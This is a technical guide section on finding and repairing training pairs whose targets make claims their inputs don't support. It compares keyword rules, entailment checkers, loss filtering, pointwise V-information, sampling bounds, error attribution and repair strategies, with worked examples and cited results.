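Some claims need no support from the input. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a system that checks a model's medical answers against heart treatment guidelines. It labels each claim as a guideline fact or a patient detail, so that it doesn't search the guidelines for a patient's age. An auditor can label opinions, greetings and ordinary recall in the same way.

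An unsupported claim can still be true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial work, counts a claim as hallucinated only if the agent's record doesn't support it and outside sources refute it. If the benchmark counted every unsupported claim, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, because outside sources confirm them. Requiring refutation suits a test of finished answers, but in a training pair whose task is to report on the input, a true but unsupported claim is still a fault. Checking whether such claims are true can still help a developer decide which faults to fix first.

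### Comparing the saved pair with the original

Checking each claim against both versions of the input gives four possible results.

| Original input | Saved input | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| supports the claim | supports the claim | no fault |
| supports the claim | doesn't support it | the pipeline removed or changed the evidence |
| doesn't support it | doesn't support it | the target's author had other evidence, or the task is recall |
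| doesn't support it | supports the claim | a checking error, or a rewrite that added something |

Truncation can't add evidence, so the claims in the last row, which seem to gain support after it, are mostly checking errors, and their number shows how noisy the comparison is. If 300 claims seem to lose support and 40 seem to gain it, and errors are equally likely in both directions, about 260 of the 300 losses are real.

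Errors may be more likely when checking against the original, because it is longer and checkers handle long texts worse. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods of detecting unsupported answers. Each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 to 0.23 lower on source texts of more than 5,000 characters than on texts of under 1,000. If the pipeline keeps the text it removes, the auditor can avoid some of this problem by checking a failing claim against only that text.

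### Rules and static analysis

The simplest detectors are rules that search for fixed signs of a fault. A rule can flag every reply that contains "in the photo" when the saved input has no image, every report on a single X-ray that contains "unchanged", and every call to a tool that the input doesn't define. Rules run fast enough to cover a whole dataset, and a person can usually confirm the fault quickly.

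Keyword searches miss faults that are worded differently, as the search for "prior" and "compar" missed "residual" in the X-ray reports. They also flag phrases that are supported. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that a pattern matcher measured a 41.2% rate of one kind of hallucination for an untuned model in one test condition. The real rate was close to zero. The matcher had flagged phrases such as "remained stable" that the model had correctly taken from its input.

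Another common rule lists the names, numbers and dates in the target that don't appear in the input. It would find "Monday", but not a contradiction that adds no new name, number or date. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, tested detectors on short stories, some with endings that contradict an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut. Looking for new names gave an F1 of 0.55, and measuring word overlap gave 0.66. If half of the stories contain a contradiction, flagging every story would score 0.67. A classifier that read the internal activity of a separate language model scored 0.75.

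For code, static analysis can report undefined names, as in the Best-fit Packing experiments. The auditor should run it on the prompt and target together, because the target can legitimately use a function defined in the prompt. Running it on the original file as well shows whether a cut caused the problem. This check misses misused functions and comments that falsely say the tests passed.

### Models that compare a claim with its input

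Entailment models estimate whether a document implies a claim, and developers can also prompt a general language model to do this. Unlike a keyword rule, both can detect that "the quake hit at the start of the working week" supports "Monday".

Checkers make many mistakes, though. Bergeron and colleagues compare them on eleven sets of human-labelled claims. The best scored 77.6% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing would score 50%. A specialised model with 7 billion parameters scored 77.4%.

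A checker's score also depends on where the test errors came from. One of the detectors that Chen and colleagues trained had an F1 of 0.996 on wrong answers that a language model had written on request, but 0.67 and 0.66 on two collections of errors that models had made naturally. A developer who tests a checker on errors written on request will therefore trust it too much. A better test is to take sound pairs and delete the sentence in each input that supports the target, which creates the same fault as truncation.

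A checker might not use the evidence. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers that ChatGPT had deliberately made faulty, then tested it with and without the source text.

| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |

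They conclude that the classifier compares answers with their sources. The result for summaries supports this, but on question answering the classifier barely needed the source and had probably learned what invented answers look like. Such a checker could easily accept "Monday" in the earthquake summary, because it looks like any other detail. Before relying on a checker, a developer should delete the inputs from some test pairs and see whether its verdicts change. The developer should also test it on the subject it will be used for, since the same classifier had an F1 of only 0.52 on biomedical claims and labelled nearly all of them as hallucinated.

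Stronger models can miss obvious faults too. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, studied plain-language summaries of medical research. Some of the summaries include the phrase "The evidence is current to" and a date that the input doesn't give. GPT-4 failed to detect these unsupported dates. A simple rule for dates would find them, so there is good reason to run several kinds of detector.

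### Filtering by loss

A mismatched pair often has a high loss, because the model can't predict the unsupported detail. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 news headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts missing from the accompanying text, such as "Thursday". These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the supported ones.

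Their method, which drops examples and doesn't shorten any text, works during training:

1. Train normally at first, because early losses say little about the data.
2. Keep the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cut-off that separates the chosen share with the highest losses.
3. Skip every new example above the cut-off, and keep updating it.

In the main experiment, they skipped the worst 60% of headlines during training. If 35% of all headlines needed invented facts, at least 25% of all headlines were supported but skipped anyway. Human raters gave the resulting model 3.79 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model that used a standard method of choosing likely text. The filtered model also discarded its own less probable headlines, so the training filter may not account for all of the improvement.

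Flores and Cohan tried the method on five datasets and found that unsupported targets didn't stand out enough. After one pass over XSum, unsupported targets had an average loss of 0.049, compared with 0.043 for supported ones. Most words in an unsupported target are ordinary, so the average mostly reflects their losses rather than those of the unsupported words.

On the medical summaries, counting only the losses on names, numbers, dates and medical terms reduced the share of outputs with an unsupported item of this kind to 20.6%, compared with 42.7% under the original filter. But on XSum, unsupported items had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so the same filter would tend to drop the wrong pairs.

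Loss also can't reveal a fault that is common enough for the model to predict. If every truncated article came with a summary that contained "Monday", the model would soon predict "Monday" with almost no loss.

### Pointwise V-information

A more direct measure is how much the input helps a model predict the target. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, call it pointwise V-information, or PVI, where V stands for the chosen family of models. It requires fine-tuning two copies of a model, g′ with the inputs and g with every input left blank. For an input x and target y,

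PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g(y)

The unit is bits, and the pairs being scored should be ones that the models weren't trained on. For an audit, the developer trains a third copy, g_T, on the transformed inputs T(x). The blank-input term cancels when one PVI is subtracted from the other:

PVI(x → y) − PVI(T(x) → y) = log₂ g′(y | x) − log₂ g_T(y | T(x))

For the weekday in the earthquake summary, with all seven days equally common, the figures could be as follows.

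| Input | Probability of "Monday" | PVI |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.98 | 2.78 bits |
| Article without the day | 0.14 | 0 bits |
| Article with a random wrong day | 0.05 | −1.51 bits |

The last row uses the earlier example in which software replaced the day in 300 of 1,000 articles. A negative PVI means the input made the target harder to predict. Ethayarajh and colleagues found several wrong labels among the examples with the lowest PVI in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

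They worked with labels, and *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to written targets by averaging over all the tokens. The paper also describes a "necessity" test, which measures whether one part of the input holds usable information that the rest doesn't. When applied to the text that a length limit removes, the test estimates the extra loss from truncation, using a real model in place of an ideal one.

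Averaging can hide unsupported targets. A loss of 2.78 bits on one word of a 20-token summary is 0.14 bits per token. If the input is missing the day in 3% of pairs, the average over the dataset is about 0.004 bits per token, below Zhang and colleagues' threshold of 0.01. An audit should therefore score each pair separately, using only the tokens that state the claim.

PVI measures how predictable a target is, not whether the input supports it. In one dataset that Ethayarajh and colleagues studied, the task is to judge whether a first sentence implies a second. For pairs where it does, the average PVI was 1.19 bits with both sentences and 0.57 bits with only the second. Nobody can judge the relation from one sentence, but the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in their wording. A supported target can also have low PVI if it is hard for the model to predict, such as the result of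 a long calculation.

A consistent error also goes undetected. If software moves every weekday in the articles back by one day, g_T learns the rule and predicts the summaries perfectly. Running g′, which was trained only on the original articles, on the changed ones would expose the error. It also avoids training a third model. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a version of this method to measure the effect of removing single words.

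### What a sample can prove

Suppose people read 300 randomly chosen pairs and find no faults. If the real fault rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A million pairs could still contain almost 10,000 faults.

The bound assumes the readers miss nothing. Chen and colleagues found that single trained annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If readers miss a fifth of the faults, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

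Random samples often miss rare faults. In the earlier example of a million conversations, 400 replies described a picture that wasn't there. A random sample of 300 conversations has an 11% chance of including at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 7,500. A rule that searches for replies about pictures could find most of the 400 in minutes.

### How many flags are right

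Suppose 2% of 10,000 pairs are mismatched, and a checker catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound pairs.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are right, or about 27%. Deleting every flagged pair would remove almost three sound pairs for each faulty one. The developer also can't read the fault rate straight from the 6.7% of pairs flagged, but can correct for the checker's errors:

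true rate = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

The record of transformations can reduce false alarms by showing which pairs to check. If truncation changed only 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs and caused all 200 faults, the developer can check just those 1,000. False alarms then drop from 490 to 40, and 82% of the flags are right. Splitting targets into claims increases false alarms. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a sound target with ten claims has a 40% chance of at least one.

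Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 flags their system raised. Only 284 were real hallucinations, while 235 were the checker's mistakes and 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. A second checker agreed with the first on 74.2% of a larger set of decisions.

They also had a doctor review 100 claims the system had accepted, without showing its verdicts, and estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). An audit needs this step too, because reviewing only flagged claims can't show what the checker missed. Repeated runs can also help. One run found 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, and three runs together found 71% to 80%. Each run repeated the whole process, including generating the answers, so repeated checking alone may not explain the gain.

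### Removing the evidence from the trained model's input

Finding faulty pairs doesn't show that the model learned from them. To test whether it did, a developer can write articles about invented earthquakes, which the model can't know about, and prepare four versions of each.

| Version | What a faithful summary says |
|---|---|
| Complete, with "Monday" | "Monday" |
| Sentence with the day removed | no day |
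| "Monday" changed to "Thursday" | "Thursday" |
| Unrelated sentence removed | "Monday" |

A model that names a day when given the second version is guessing. If it also writes "Monday" when given the third, it is ignoring evidence it has. Someone should read the altered articles first, because a phrase such as "the day before Tuesday's election" still reveals the day. If the earthquakes are real, the second version can't separate guessing from recall, but the third shows whether the model's memory overrides the text.

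The same test works with a covered object in a photograph, a missing tool result or a deleted message. With 200 test inputs, a measured rate of 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The developer should also test a copy trained on corrected pairs, since the original model may have made unsupported claims before fine-tuning.

Some models keep the same wording even when their probabilities change. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes a measure called ConSens, which compares how well a model predicts a text with and without the context. If "Monday" is almost as probable after its source sentence is removed from the context, the model wasn't relying on that sentence.

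### Tracing a false claim to its training pairs

When a model repeats a stock phrase, such as "The evidence is current to", a developer can search the training targets for it and read the inputs saved with the matching targets. This doesn't work for invented names, which differ every time.

Other methods estimate how much each training pair raised the probability of a particular output. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, tested several by planting errors in XSum. In 2,383 pairs, for example, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary but not in the article. On a scale where 100 means that a method ranks all the planted pairs first, a widely used method called TracIn scored 3 and a search for similar words scored 13. Their own method scored 93. It works as follows:

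1. Collect a few of the model's wrong outputs and correct each one with as few changes as possible.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one briefly on the corrected outputs and the other on the wrong ones.
3. Measure each copy's loss on every training pair. A pair that suits the "wrong" copy better probably encouraged the error.
4. Train a small classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring pairs, and use it to score the rest.
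5. Remove the worst pairs, retrain the model and count the errors again.

Without the comparison in step 3, the score on one kind of planted error fell from 96 to 18, because many pairs make a wrong output more likely just by resembling it.

They then tried the method on real data, starting from 20 New York Times summaries in which a model had invented a person's name.

| Training pairs removed | Summaries with an invented name |
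|---|---|
| None | 18.05% |
| 50,000 chosen by TracIn | 17.86% |
| 50,000 chosen by word search | 14.81% |
| 23,000 whose target names someone missing from the article | 7.14% |
| 50,000 chosen by the new method | 5.24% |

Removing 50,000 pairs chosen by TracIn changed almost nothing, so the improvement doesn't come from having less data. But the simple name check achieved most of that improvement with fewer than half the deletions. It also slightly increased the summaries' overlap with the reference summaries, while the new method reduced it. A developer who knows what the fault looks like should therefore check the pairs directly. Tracing is more useful when the cause is unclear, though it will rank some pairs highest even if the real cause is a grader that rewards guesses. After tracing, the developer should look up the top-ranked pairs in the record of transformations. If most of them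 went through the same cut or crop, the developer can fix that step instead of deleting the pairs.

### Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on whether the evidence still exists and what the model should do without it.

| Situation | Repair | Earthquake example |
|---|---|---|
| The pipeline removed evidence that it can keep | restore the evidence | raise the length limit |
| The evidence is unavailable, but the rest of the target is sound | trim the target | "An earthquake struck the coast." |
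| The user asks for the missing detail | change the target to an abstention | "The article does not give the day." |
| Little of the target is sound, or nobody knows the right answer | discard the pair | the summary belongs to another article |

Restoring the evidence is usually best, because the model can still learn from the full target. Besides raising a limit, a developer can use Best-fit Packing to keep documents whole, crop images less aggressively, or keep tool results with the replies that cite them. Trimming the target loses detail and can damage the text, as happened with the rewritten radiology reports, but it also works for details that are in the picture but too fine for the model to see, as in KnowAda. Abstentions are worth adding where real users will send incomplete requests, as long as the data also contains similar requests with complete evidence.

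Flores and Cohan searched each target for names, numbers, dates and medical terms missing from the input, then compared trimming (deleting the sentence that contained them) with discarding (deleting the whole pair). The last three columns show the share of the trained model's outputs that contained such an item.

| Dataset | Pairs left after discarding | No cleaning | Sentence deleted | Pair discarded |
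|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 245 of 3,568 | 69.3% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi (medical text) | 857 of 1,397 | 35.7% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 18,229 of 20,000 | 17.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 187,465 of 287,113 | 68.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 110,745 of 204,045 | 76.9% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Deleting sentences gave a lower rate than discarding whole pairs on MedEasi, ASSET and CNN/Daily Mail. It kept far more data on only two of the five datasets, CNN/Daily Mail (285,160 pairs) and Cochrane (3,479 pairs). On Cochrane, discarding whole pairs left only 7% of the training set. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so the two methods are almost the same there. Each result comes from one training run. The same kind of search chose what to delete and measured the outcome, so other kinds of faults could have remained. Shorter targets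 may also explain part of the improvement, as with KnowAda.

Repairs can introduce new faults. Masimov and colleagues' system rewrote the claims it had flagged, and those rewrites caused 35% of the genuine errors left in its final answers. In some cases the checker had wrongly rejected a correct claim. A developer who uses a language model to trim targets or write abstentions should check the repaired pairs the same way as the originals, starting with what the model receives.
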